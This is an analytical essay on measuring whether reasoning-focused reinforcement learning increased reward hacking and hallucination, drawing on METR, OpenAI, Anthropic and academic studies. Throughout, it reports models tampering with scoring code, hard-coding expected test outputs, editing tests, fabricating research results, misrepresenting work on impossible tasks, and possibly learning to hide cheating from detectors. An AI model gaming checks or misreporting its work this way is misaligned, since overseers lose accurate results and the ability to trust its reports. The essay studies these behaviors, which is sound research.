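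The habit can then carry over to tests that give the model no reward. METR's evaluations are such tests, and its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* treats cheating on them as evidence of what a model learned in training. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) cites a more direct case, in which Anthropic attributed some of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's test-specific shortcuts to RL that had rewarded such shortcuts.

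Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues use "specification gaming" to mean reward hacking outside training, and they also count sycophancy, a known risk of RLHF, as a form of it. Under that definition GPT-4o already reward hacked, so a series needs a narrower definition, such as exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored.

### METR's counts for o3

Before o3's release, METR tested it on HCAST, which consists mostly of software tasks, and RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems in AI. o3's hacks included tampering with the scoring code and finding an answer that the task already contained. The table regroups METR's counts to separate the tasks with hacks from the rest.

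| Tasks | Runs with a hack | Runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: speed up a GPU calculation (the kernel task) | 6 | 24 | 25% |
| RE-Bench: build a solver for programming contests | 12 | 28 | 43% |
| RE-Bench: speed up a training script | 21 | 21 | 100% |
| RE-Bench: all other tasks | 0 | 55 | 0% |
| HCAST: two task families | 8 | 24 | 33% |
| HCAST: all other tasks | 0 | 1,063 | 0% |

The overall hacking rates are 0.7% on HCAST and 30% on RE-Bench. METR says hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench. Dividing the rounded percentages gives 43, but METR's raw counts give about 41. METR suggests that seeing the entire scoring function on RE-Bench made cheating easier and may have given the model the idea. RE-Bench tasks may also be harder, and METR used different scaffolds for the two sets of tasks.

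Part of the ratio could also come from how thoroughly METR searched for hacks. On RE-Bench, METR's staff inspected runs with suspiciously high scores, then read every run of the three tasks where they had found hacks. This turned up far more hacks than checking high scores alone. On HCAST, they reviewed only the runs that another model flagged as suspicious.

For the kernel task, OpenAI's summary reports 5 successful hacks in 24 runs (21%, with a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 40%). METR's table lists 6 hacks in 24 runs (12% to 45%), possibly because it also includes failed attempts. With either count, another model could score 15% or 35% on this task without being reliably different from o3.

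The 0.7% figure depends heavily on which tasks HCAST includes. Treating the 1,087 runs as independent gives an interval of 0.4% to 1.4%, which is too narrow because all eight hacks came from two task families that supplied only 2% of the runs. Without those two families, o3's rate would have been zero.

A pooled rate is even more sensitive to the choice of tasks. If RE-Bench made up 10% of all runs, o3's combined rate would be about 3.7%, and at 20% it would be about 6.7%. A tester who moved toward longer research tasks as models improved would record a steep rise in reward hacking even if the rate on each task stayed the same. A usable series therefore needs a separate rate for each task, or at least fixed task weights.

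METR's judgments about what to count also affect the totals. On the programming-contest task, o3 often tried to read answers that it wrongly believed were available. METR counted these attempts as hacks because they seemed like a habit from training, but concedes that they may not be cheating. METR left out another RE-Bench task, on which models used forbidden operations, because it couldn't tell whether the models were exploiting a weak checker or had forgotten the instructions.

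Misunderstanding doesn't explain all of o3's behavior. After one hack, METR asked o3 whether its plan matched what the user intended, and o3 answered no in all 10 trials. METR also added instructions to the training-script task and ran each version 20 times. The share of first responses that planned a hack was 80% with the original prompt, 80% with a request not to cheat, 70% with a request not to reward hack, and 95% with a request to use only methods the designer likely intended. With 20 runs each, chance could explain most of these differences, so the results mainly show that no instruction had a large effect.

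### o1 and the Claude models

METR noticed similar behavior in o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet but gives no rates for either. Its staff had the impression that o3 hacked substantially more often than earlier models. They had read many transcripts, so their impression deserves some weight, but it can't be used as a data point.

When Anthropic released its first reasoning model, its *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* documented reward hacking in agentic settings, where a model works through a task over many steps. Passages quoted in *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking* describe a model that occasionally returned the expected test values instead of writing a general solution, and sometimes changed the tests. Anthropic's user testing missed this because it happened infrequently in normal use. The model typically did it after several failed attempts, so its hacking rate would depend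 on how hard the tasks were.

Anthropic (2025) also tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 for reward hacking. An excerpt from their system card in a Lean community (2025) discussion gives hard-coding and special-casing as examples. Hard-coding means writing the expected outputs directly into a program, and special-casing means writing a solution too narrow to work beyond the tests. According to the excerpt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had shown a tendency toward these behaviors.

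Some results in that card differ between editions, so it is worth checking the edition before copying numbers. In September 2025, Anthropic corrected the card's results for a set of impossible coding tasks, about a month after publishing the right values in an addendum for Claude Opus 4.1. A series built from the May edition would contain the wrong values, and statistical tests could not detect the error.

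Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 against other leading models in eight settings. These two had the lowest average rates of reward hacking, and xAI's Grok 4 had the highest. METR and Anthropic, however, both describe Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a notable reward hacker. The findings don't conflict, because they concern different tasks and comparison models, but they can't be plotted as a single trend.

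### Why the earlier half is missing

GPT-4o and its predecessors came out when most behavior tests consisted of single questions or short conversations, which give a model no scoring code to alter and no files to search. METR ran several older models on its agentic tasks to measure their time horizons, but many were too weak to get far. On METR's older suite, GPT-4's time horizon was about 5 minutes and GPT-4o's about 9, compared with 92 for o3. A model that can't get a program to run is unlikely to get as far as tampering with the code that grades it.

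Testers also had less reason to look for reward hacking in earlier models. METR describes increasingly clear examples over the few months before its June 2025 post, and it developed its methods for finding them on recent models. Reward hacking is harder to find in non-reasoning models because they produce no chain of thought to read.

METR found reward hacks in a non-reasoning model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), which Anthropic released in October 2024. It had applied its two search methods to the model's RE-Bench runs to compare them. Both methods found two of the hacks, the monitoring model alone found two more, and the high-score check alone found one. METR doesn't give the number of runs, so we can't calculate a rate from these five hacks, but they show that the earlier half of the series isn't all zeros.

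They also give a rough idea of how many hacks the search missed. The monitor caught two of the three hacks that the high-score check found, which suggests that it caught about two-thirds of all hacks. It caught four in total, so there may have been about six. This estimate assumes that the methods miss hacks independently, but a subtle hack could easily escape both.

### What zero hacks would prove

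Suppose a tester runs GPT-4o on a set of tasks and finds no hacks. That doesn't mean its rate is zero. If the true rate is *p* and runs are independent, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 50 clean runs, the upper bound is about 6%, and with 100 it is 3%. Ruling out o3's HCAST rate of 0.7% takes about 430 clean runs (3 / 0.007). An older model with 100 clean runs could still have had four times o3's rate.

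This calculation treats 0.7% as exact, but it comes from only eight hacks. Allowing for that uncertainty, it takes roughly 500 clean runs to show that an older model has a lower rate than o3. The search also has to be equally thorough for both models. A tester who finds only two-thirds of the hacks needs about 640 clean runs to rule out a true rate of 0.7%.

Choosing tasks with a known flaw greatly reduces the number of runs needed. On the two HCAST families where o3 hacked in a third of runs, eight runs without hacking would be enough to exclude that rate. On the training-script task, where o3 hacked every time, five runs without hacking would put the upper bound on the hacking rate at 45%.

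The older model's rate may well be lower than o3's but above zero, which is harder to show. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between 0.3% and 0.7% requires about 4,900 runs of each model. If the older model also hacked at three-sevenths of o3's rate on the two hackable families (14% against 33%), about 75 runs of each model on those families would be enough. Runs of the same task are often similar, so it's better to spread them over many hackable tasks than to repeat one task 75 times.

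### Propensity, opportunity and skill

A low hacking rate can mean that a model is unwilling to cheat, never had the chance, or wasn't good enough at it. The measured rate of successful hacks is a product of four shares:

measured rate = runs with an exploitable flaw × those in which the model tries to exploit it × tries that succeed × successes that the tester detects

Only the second share, how often the model tries to exploit a flaw when there is one, reflects its propensity to cheat. Suppose a tenth of all runs contain a flaw, a model tries to exploit it in a quarter of those, and the tester catches every hack. If 8% of the model's attempts succeed, the measured rate is 0.2%. A more skilled successor that tries equally often but succeeds 80% of the time has a measured rate of 2%, ten times as high, even though it is no more willing to cheat.

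Counting failed attempts removes the third share. But skill still affects the second, because a model can't try to exploit a flaw it hasn't noticed. In the cleanest test of propensity, evaluators therefore tell every model about the flaw and make it easy to exploit.

Running old and new models on the same hackable tasks, with the same prompts and the same search for hacks, gives them the same opportunity to hack and the same chance of being caught. Developers have withdrawn many older models, but those with downloadable parameters are still available. If METR has kept the transcripts of the runs behind its time horizons for GPT-4 and GPT-4o, it could also search those for hacks without running either model again.

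METR came close to such a comparison in June 2025 with six open models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. It ran each model eight times on 131 tasks from HCAST and RE-Bench. A monitor based on o4-mini scored the transcripts for signs of cheating, and METR's staff then read the transcripts that scored at least 8 out of 10.

| Model | Reasoning model | Time horizon (minutes) | Cheating attempts in 1,048 runs | Rate |
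|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | No | 2.2 | 3 | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | No | 5.2 | 2 | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 18 | 10 | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | No | 23 | 6 | 0.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 27 | 2 | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | Yes | 31 | 15 | 1.4% |

The table doesn't show a clear jump. Together, the non-reasoning models tried to cheat in 0.5% of runs and the reasoning models in 0.8%, a difference that chance could easily produce. DeepSeek-V3 cheated more often than DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built from it. The largest gap is between two reasoning models, both versions of DeepSeek-R1.

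These counts also have weaknesses. METR gave the DeepSeek-R1 models four times the token budget of the others. It also ran both DeepSeek-V3 versions at a temperature of zero, which makes a model's repeated runs more alike. With eight runs per task, DeepSeek-V3's ten attempts could have come from as few as two tasks.

None of the cheating attempts earned a full score, so a tester who counted only hacks that did would have recorded zero for all six models, then five successes in 24 runs for o3 on the kernel task. Reward hacking would seem to appear suddenly with o3, but counting attempts shows that earlier models had already tried it.

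### Four models before and after reasoning RL

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues made a more direct comparison, using four pairs of open models. In each pair, developers had trained the second model from the first with reasoning RL, in one case combined with preference training.

The eight settings vary in how much skill a hack requires. In one, a multiple-choice question comes with a note that the grader will give the most points for a particular wrong answer, so the model only has to pick it. In another, the model must log confirmed sales but can reach its quota only by including an invalid one. In the programming settings, the model gets three tries at a problem with one incorrect test, and a submission counts as a hack if it passes every test, including the incorrect one. The data-entry setting includes a task with an empty description, and a loose check accepts an invented answer.

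The hacking rate rose in all four pairs, by 32% to 170% relative to the earlier model. The smallest rise was for OLMo 3, whose earlier version had already learned from other models' reasoning. The next smallest was 56%, from DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-R1. Averaged over models, the rate rose in seven of the eight settings.

The average rise was 301% in the three coding settings, which include data entry, and 43% in the other five. The researchers suggest that the rise was larger in coding because much of the training used coding problems. Skill probably contributes too. They observed that the earlier models had more trouble making progress in complicated settings such as data entry, and without progress they could not hack. The 43% rise is the better guide to how inclined models are to hack, because most of the hacks in those five settings take little technical skill.

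From DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-R1, the hacking rate rose by 56% in this newer study, but cheating attempts fell from 10 to 2 in METR's. METR's tasks were meant to resist cheating, whereas every setting in the newer study offered an opportunity to hack. A model could hack more often when a flaw is obvious and still hack rarely when it has to find one. METR's decrease is also based on only 12 cheating attempts, so the newer study is stronger evidence about the models' propensity to hack.

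Letting a model reason for longer affected hacking less than training did. All six models with adjustable effort hacked more at high effort than at low, though the error bars overlapped for three of them. More reasoning doesn't always increase hacking, since the two Claude models hacked at least as much with reasoning switched off as at any other setting.

Prompts mattered more here than they had for o3 in METR's test. When the prompt told models to skip any task they couldn't do, hacking in the data-entry setting fell below 3% for every model except Grok 4, where it fell to 7%. Explicitly telling models not to use the exploit brought hacking close to zero in the sales setting but reduced it less in the programming settings. A tester who adds such an instruction partway through a series could easily create a false improvement.

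### After the break

More data is available on reasoning models, but the measures keep changing. On OpenAI's impossible coding tasks, described in the previous section, gpt-5-thinking responded deceptively in 17% of cases and o3 in 47%. gpt-5-thinking did better than o3 on 10 of the 11 types of obstacle.

That is a large improvement, but OpenAI measured whether the model misrepresented what it had done, which is different from reward hacking. Either can happen without the other. A model might alter a test and openly admit it, or falsely claim to have finished an impossible task without exploiting a scoring flaw. The tasks also resembled gpt-5-thinking's training. The 0.17 therefore doesn't belong on the same chart as METR's 0.7% or 30%.

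Anthropic has continued to report on reward hacking, including in its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025). *Reward Hacking in Claude Code RL Training* (Liu and Hu, 2026) compiles the company's figures from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Mythos Preview. This series is longer than METR's, but it starts with Anthropic's first reasoning model, so every point has *D* = 1. Outsiders can't extend it backwards because Anthropic hasn't released the coding tests it used for the Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 models. Anthropic could extend it by running those tests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

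METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had evaluated with its ReAct scaffold. According to R&D World, OpenAI acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results" in its system card. METR's statement doesn't give the rate, and METR warns that the scaffold's prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often it observes cheating.

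METR's definition may also have widened. In 2025, METR excluded the RE-Bench task with forbidden operations, but in 2026 it counted strategies that the task disallowed as well as exploits of bugs. Sol may well cheat more often than o3, but the published figures can't show by how much.

A future fall in these rates would also be hard to interpret, because training a model against a cheating detector can teach it to cheat in ways the detector misses, as METR warned in 2025. In its report on Sol, METR found it somewhat reassuring that the bad behavior was open, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR would be more worried if later models showed far less bad behavior, since they might have learned to hide it.

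### What cheating does to capability scores

Cheating also distorts measures of skill. Suppose a model attempts a task ten times. It succeeds honestly three times, fails honestly twice, and passes by cheating five times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 60% if the tester discards those runs. The choice of how to count cheating also greatly changed Sol's measured time horizon.

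| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. At the 131-day doubling time METR found for models since 2023, that gap equals more than a year and a half of progress. The choice also affects how models rank. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos.

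Each treatment depends on an assumption about how the model would have performed without cheating. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model would have failed every time, which probably understates its skill. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the runs could overstate its skill, because models may cheat most on tasks that they can't otherwise solve. For Sol, discarding them also left several of the most informative long tasks with no data.

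METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, and judged that Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models.

When o3 came out, METR also scored successful hacks as zero, so the rule is not new. But even an unchanged rule affects scores more as cheating becomes more common. A rise in cheating can look like slower capability progress if cheating counts as failure, or faster progress if it counts as success. A capability series should therefore report each score under both rules, along with the detected cheating rate.

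The same problem arises when plotting reward hacking against capability to see whether reasoning models cheat more than equally capable older ones. If capability is measured by time horizon, cheating changes both a model's reward hacking rate and its measured capability. Measuring capability with tests that have no known exploits would avoid this.

### New, newly possible or newly measured?

Some non-reasoning models also reward hack. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) did so in at least five runs, and DeepSeek-V3 tried in ten. Both models came out after o1-preview, but Qwen2-72B, which made three attempts, came out before it. This makes it hard to argue that reasoning RL created the behavior.

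The 43% rise in hacking outside coding suggests that reasoning RL made models more willing to hack as well as better at it. Hacks in those settings take hardly any skill, so greater ability alone should have made little difference. The figure averages a handful of settings and four pairs of open models, so its exact size means little. Nobody has yet separated willingness from skill in the much larger rise in coding.

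For the historical series, it is harder to dismiss the idea that earlier models also hacked but nobody measured it. METR searched six open models for hacking, in the only search here that treated older and newer models nearly alike on long agentic tasks. It found no clear difference between them, but with so few attempts it could have missed a doubling of the rate.

Reasoning RL probably raised reward hacking, but the evidence comes from comparing pairs of models, not from a trend. Published rates for models from before the break are too sparse to fit the earlier trend line that a Chow test requires.

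## Separating reasoning training from what changed with it

A fitted break can show when a behavior changed, but the date alone doesn't identify the cause. When OpenAI introduced reasoning RL in September 2024, it changed other things about its models too, and so did the developers that followed.

In its card for o1, OpenAI reported that on its harder refusal test, GPT-4o responded safely to 71% of requests for disallowed content and o1 to 92%. The 21-point gain may not be entirely due to reasoning RL, because OpenAI had also trained o1 to reason about the company's safety policies before answering such requests. A developer that did extensive reinforcement learning on math and code without any policy training might see no change in the refusal score.

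Other results narrow the possibilities a little. o1-mini scored 93% although it has far less factual knowledge than o1, so greater knowledge probably doesn't explain o1's gain. o1 also complied with slightly more of the harmless requests that sound harmful (94%, against 92% for GPT-4o), so it wasn't simply refusing more requests overall. GPT-4o reached 83% by February 2025 without becoming a reasoning model, so unless OpenAI changed the test, ordinary updates can produce more than half of a gain this size. These results don't separate the effect of reasoning RL from that of the policy training, because o1 and o1-mini had both.

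### What arrived together

Reasoning models usually differ from their predecessors in at least five ways, including that they received more reinforcement learning of every kind and that they write much more text before answering. Users could get some of the effect of that extra text from older models by asking them to think step by step.

Tool use came later, at least for OpenAI, whose o3 and o4-mini could search the web and run code while reasoning. Hallucination rates also rose with that release. OpenAI (2025), in its half of a joint evaluation with Anthropic, suggests that its models struggle on factual tests without browsing because it trained them on the assumption that they could browse. If this was more true of o3 than of o1, part of the rise in o3's hallucination rate came from tools.

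Developers may also switch to a new pretrained model. OpenAI's system card for o1 describes the pretraining data in general terms but doesn't say whether o1 and GPT-4o started from the same model.

Developers change safety training independently of reasoning training. With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced "safe-completions," which trains a model to keep its answer safe instead of deciding whether to refuse the request. OpenAI used this method for every GPT-5 model, reasoning or not, and says it improved safety both in controlled internal experiments and in the comparison with o3. A time series of refusal rates for reasoning models could therefore have a second break in August 2025 that reasoning RL did not cause.

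### Training runs from one base model

The strongest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers train copies of one model in different ways and give them all the same test. The copies share their pretraining, size and architecture, so any difference in their results must come from the training the researchers varied or from chance.

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) used reinforcement learning to train four open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, each on about 40,000 competition math problems. They instructed the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer, but rewarded only correct answers. In another run, they replaced 10% of the problems with unanswerable versions, made for example by deleting a necessary number, and rewarded "I don't know" on those. The table shows how often each model then declined unanswerable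 questions.

| Model | Math: ordinary RL | Math: 10% unanswerable | Factual: ordinary RL | Factual: 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% |

After ordinary RL, the models declined almost no questions, and Shi and colleagues report that it could cut refusal rates by more than 80%. But when the training rewarded declining on a tenth of the problems, three of the four models declined most unanswerable questions. Both runs used the same algorithm and the same number of problems. Reinforcement learning on math therefore doesn't have to make a model guess, and the outcome depends heavily on whether the training ever rewards "I don't know."

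Accuracy fell by at most 5 percentage points on four of the five solvable math benchmarks, and by up to 10 on the fifth, which has only 40 questions. Because all five cover math, they don't test whether a model that declines 99% of unanswerable factual questions would also decline factual questions it could answer.

The size of the reward matters too. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied rewards that a model can earn by bluffing. Suppose a model must say whether a program has a bug. If it reports one, it has to give an input on which the program fails, and a checker can confirm this. If it calls the program correct, tests can't prove the claim, so the reward pays for it unchecked. On a buggy program, the bluff earns *b* for certain. Reporting the bug earns *r* with probability *p*, the model's success rate at finding a failing input. Honesty pays better if

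*pr* > *b*

One of their code models started with *p* = 0.735, so *r* had to be at least 1.36 times *b*.

The main experiments used logic puzzles, where bluffing means claiming, without a valid proof, that a conclusion follows. They set *pr*/*b* to 0.95, slightly in favor of bluffing. In four runs, an honest answer was rewarded only if a checker accepted the supporting work. In four others, honest answers were rewarded at random, at the model's initial success rate, so the average reward was the same under both schemes at the start. Honesty fell at first in all four runs with the checker, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. All four random-reward runs collapsed into bluffing. Only with the checker did the model get more reward for improving at honest answers, and as *p* rose, honesty became the better strategy.

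The order of training also mattered. On harder puzzles, honesty fell to between 4% and 15% in three runs that started at a ratio of 0.92, and was at most 47% after 160 steps. When the same model trained under a more generous reward before the ratio was cut to 0.92, honesty stayed at or above 67% in all three runs.

Reasoning RL may therefore have no single effect on a behavior to estimate. Two releases with nearly identical rewards could end up on opposite sides of the threshold, and the jump *c* in the break equation would average over training methods that increase the behavior and methods that reduce it. But Bottman and Oblomkov used small models and deliberately made bluffing profitable, so their results don't show how often such reversals happen in commercial training.

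Other small-scale experiments from 2026 also show that the reward can move behavior either way. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for "I don't know" and found that it directly controlled the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that learned through reinforcement learning to decline unanswerable questions and explain what was missing, while maintaining its performance on answerable ones.

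Some developers publish the intermediate versions of a model, so outsiders can make a similar comparison without training anything themselves. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) used the Tülu 3 series, which starts from Llama 3.1 and has a public version after each stage of post-training. The benchmark has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets, and the main score is the share on which a model abstains. On most types of question, abstention tended to improve through supervised fine-tuning and preference training, then get worse after reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards. The larger, 70-billion-parameter version gave consistent results. The comparison isolates the last stage well, but Tülu 3 doesn't produce the very long chains of thought of o1 or DeepSeek-R1, so the results are better evidence about the reward than about long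 reasoning.

Even controlled runs can mislead if training changes how a model formats its answers. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tracked a 1.5-billion-parameter model through reinforcement learning on math. Its accuracy rose from 5.0% to 17.5% under a strict grader that required the answer in a particular wrapper. But the share of answers with the wrapper also rose, from 9.2% to 53.3%, and accuracy changed much less under a lenient grader that ignored formatting. Much of the early gain came from the model using the required wrapper more often.

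A hallucination test that checks for "I don't know" in a fixed place has the same weakness. Scoring each response again with a lenient grader would reveal it.

Du and colleagues also found that longer training modestly improved reasoning. After 2,000 more steps, accuracy under the lenient grader rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. A short academic run may therefore cover mostly the formatting phase, whereas DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps.

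### Released pairs

Few people can afford to train a large model twice, so most studies compare matched pairs, meaning two models, or two settings of one model, that differ as far as possible only in reasoning. Pairs of released models let researchers study training at full scale, but the developer chose what else to change and may not have documented it.

Kirichenko and colleagues' best-known result comes from comparing two such pairs: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen2.5 32B. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average, even on math and science questions. They often expressed uncertainty in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer.

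The developers made both reasoning versions by supervised fine-tuning on reasoning written by other models. The pairs therefore show what can happen when a model imitates long reasoning, although people cite them as evidence about reasoning RL. The testers also forced a final answer after 4,000 tokens of thinking, which could have cut off some models' reasoning before it led them to abstain.

*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) groups pairs of models by the kind of training that differs between them. The table shows accuracy on two sets of factual questions for five of the twelve pairs.

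| Training added | Pair | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, then RL | DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% → 28.5% | 76.8% → 79.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then RL | GLM-4-32B-Base → GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4% → 9.0% | 68.1% → 70.8% |
| RL only | Qwen2.5-32B → DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7% → 5.9% | 64.1% → 58.5% |
| RL only | MiMo-7B-Base → MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9% → 1.8% | 45.4% → 15.5% |
| Fine-tuning only | Llama-3.3-70B → R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 21.9% → 16.9% | 74.1% → 75.2% |

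Yao and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning followed by RL reduces hallucination, and that either stage alone tends to increase it. Their results don't quite support this, because they measured accuracy and not the hallucination rate. A model can give more correct answers and also more false ones, as o3 did compared with o1 on PersonQA. DeepSeek-R1 answered 28.5% of SimpleQA questions correctly, but the other 71.5% include both wrong answers and questions it declined, and only the wrong answers are hallucinations.

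The drops in the RL-only pairs are also ambiguous. Yao and colleagues observed that these models often got stuck repeating themselves or gave a final answer that didn't match their reasoning. A model that repeats itself until it runs out of tokens scores zero without stating anything false.

DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 also differ in more than reasoning training. DeepSeek built both from the same pretrained model, V3-Base, but gave V3 its own post-training. Comparing them therefore mixes the effect of R1's training with the effect of lacking V3's post-training. Yao and colleagues used V3 because V3-Base was too expensive to run and no company offered access to it.

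The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Li and Ng that reaches the opposite conclusion, that RL often increases hallucination even after fine-tuning. Different metrics could explain some of the disagreement, and so could different rewards, given the results of the controlled runs.

Alibaba released the "Instruct" and "Thinking" versions of Qwen3 within days of each other, so newer pretraining data or a newer test is unlikely to explain a difference between them. But Alibaba gave each version its own post-training, and the Instruct version may also have had heavy reinforcement learning. If so, comparing the two would understate the effect of reasoning RL.

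The wording of a question can also change the result. *PhantomBench* (2026) asks models about terms and entities that don't exist. Reasoning models hallucinated more often overall. They were more likely to abstain when asked whether the thing existed, but did worse when asked for its meaning, date or place as if it existed. A series that uses only one of these question types could therefore show a break for better or worse, depending on the type.

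Studies of image tasks are consistent with the overall *PhantomBench* result. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (2025) compares eight reasoning models with the Qwen2.5-VL models they came from, and the reasoning versions hallucinated more across five benchmarks. However, further training on reasoning tasks might weaken a model's perception even if the model never reasons at length.

### One model with reasoning on and off

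A tester can keep a hybrid model's parameters fixed and change only whether it reasons before answering. This comparison is easy to run and precise, but it measures the effect of using reasoning, which can be quite different from the effect of training a model to reason.

*HalluWorld* (2026) checks models' statements against a simulated world whose true state the researchers know. The table shows its hallucination rates at each reasoning setting, overall and for causal questions, the only category that got clearly worse.

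| Reasoning | GPT-5.5, overall | GPT-5.5, causal | Claude Sonnet 4.6, overall | Claude Sonnet 4.6, causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 4.8% | 24.5% | 7.2% | 19.7% |
| Low | 5.0% | 25.9% | 8.1% | 25.0% |
| Medium | 5.0% | 25.3% | 7.7% | 24.0% |
| High | 4.8% | 24.7% | 8.0% | 25.9% |
| Max | not tested | not tested | 8.1% | 27.1% |

Reasoning made almost no difference for GPT-5.5. Claude Sonnet 4.6's overall rate rose by only about 1 percentage point, but its rate on causal questions rose by 7. In both models, most of any change appears as soon as reasoning is switched on, and further reasoning effort adds little.

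It would be a mistake to conclude from GPT-5.5's flat results that reasoning RL didn't affect its hallucination rate. Suppose an older model fabricates answers to 20% of questions, and that reasoning RL raises this to 30% whether or not the trained model reasons first. The on/off comparison would find no effect, although training had raised the rate by 10 points. The full change has two parts:

total change = (trained, off − untrained) + (trained, on − trained, off)

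Switching reasoning on and off measures only the effect of the written reasoning. To measure the effect of the training, a tester needs the model from before reasoning RL. Instructing that earlier model to think step by step also helps, because it shows whether written reasoning has the same effect without the training.

Token limits can distort these comparisons too. In *PhantomBench*, the open model GPT-OSS-20B hallucinated less at medium effort than at low. But at medium and high effort it often hit the token limit before finishing, and an unfinished response may contain no answer to mark as false. Kirichenko and colleagues cut off s1.1's reasoning at five lengths from 512 to 4,096 tokens. More reasoning improved accuracy, while abstention stayed flat on one set of math problems and fell on another. They got mixed results from o1's effort setting and couldn't tell why, because OpenAI doesn't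 disclose what the setting changes.

The joint evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic covers scheming as well as hallucination. Scheming here means taking a forbidden action or lying about it, and OpenAI measured it in 13 simulated tasks that each model attempted 100 times. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 mostly with reasoning on, and repeated some tests with it off. Opus 4 schemed more with reasoning on than off. Across all the models, OpenAI found no consistent difference between reasoning and non-reasoning models, and each company's highest and lowest rates both came from reasoning models. OpenAI had developed almost all of these tasks by looking for failures in its own smaller reasoning models, so the rates aren't a fair comparison between companies.

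The same evaluation bears on o1's refusal score. OpenAI's and Anthropic's reasoning models resisted most attempts to trick them into giving disallowed content, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 produced it more often. If reasoning while answering were responsible, the Claude models should have been easier to trick with reasoning off, but in the math-tutor test they did better that way. This is only one test, on another developer's models, but it suggests that training accounts for some of the resistance credited to reasoning. It would be worth running OpenAI's refusal test on a hybrid model with reasoning on and off.

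### Comparing two product lines

When nobody has a good matched pair, an analyst can compare changes over time in two groups. This method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in a control group from the change in the group that received the treatment:

effect = (*T*₁ − *T*₀) − (*C*₁ − *C*₀)

*T* is the treated group, *C* is the control group, and 0 and 1 mark the periods before and after treatment. Anything that affects both groups equally cancels out. The method assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the treatment, an assumption called parallel trends.

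OpenAI's release of GPT-5 suits this method because the company replaced two product lines at once. The GPT-5 system card lists SimpleQA hallucination rates for the old and new model in each line.

| Product line | Old model | New model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning (o3 → gpt-5-thinking) | 0.46 | 0.40 | −0.06 |
| Non-reasoning (GPT-4o → gpt-5-main) | 0.52 | 0.47 | −0.05 |
| Difference | | | −0.01 |

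With about 4,000 questions per model, each fall is too large to be chance, but the difference between the two falls could be chance. Its 95% interval runs from about −0.04 to +0.02 if the four results are independent. The nearly equal falls suggest a shared cause, such as new training data or the work on factual accuracy that OpenAI did for the whole GPT-5 family. The changes in answers were also similar. Per 100 questions, gpt-5-main gave 5 fewer wrong answers than GPT-4o, 2 more right answers and 3 more abstentions. Compared with o3, gpt-5-thinking gave 6 fewer wrong answers, 1 more right answer and 5 more abstentions.

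This calculation estimates whether the reasoning line improved more than the other line in that generation. It doesn't estimate the effect of adopting reasoning RL, because o3 already had it. An analyst with only the o3 and gpt-5-thinking results might have credited the whole 0.06 improvement to better reasoning training, even though a model without that training improved almost as much.

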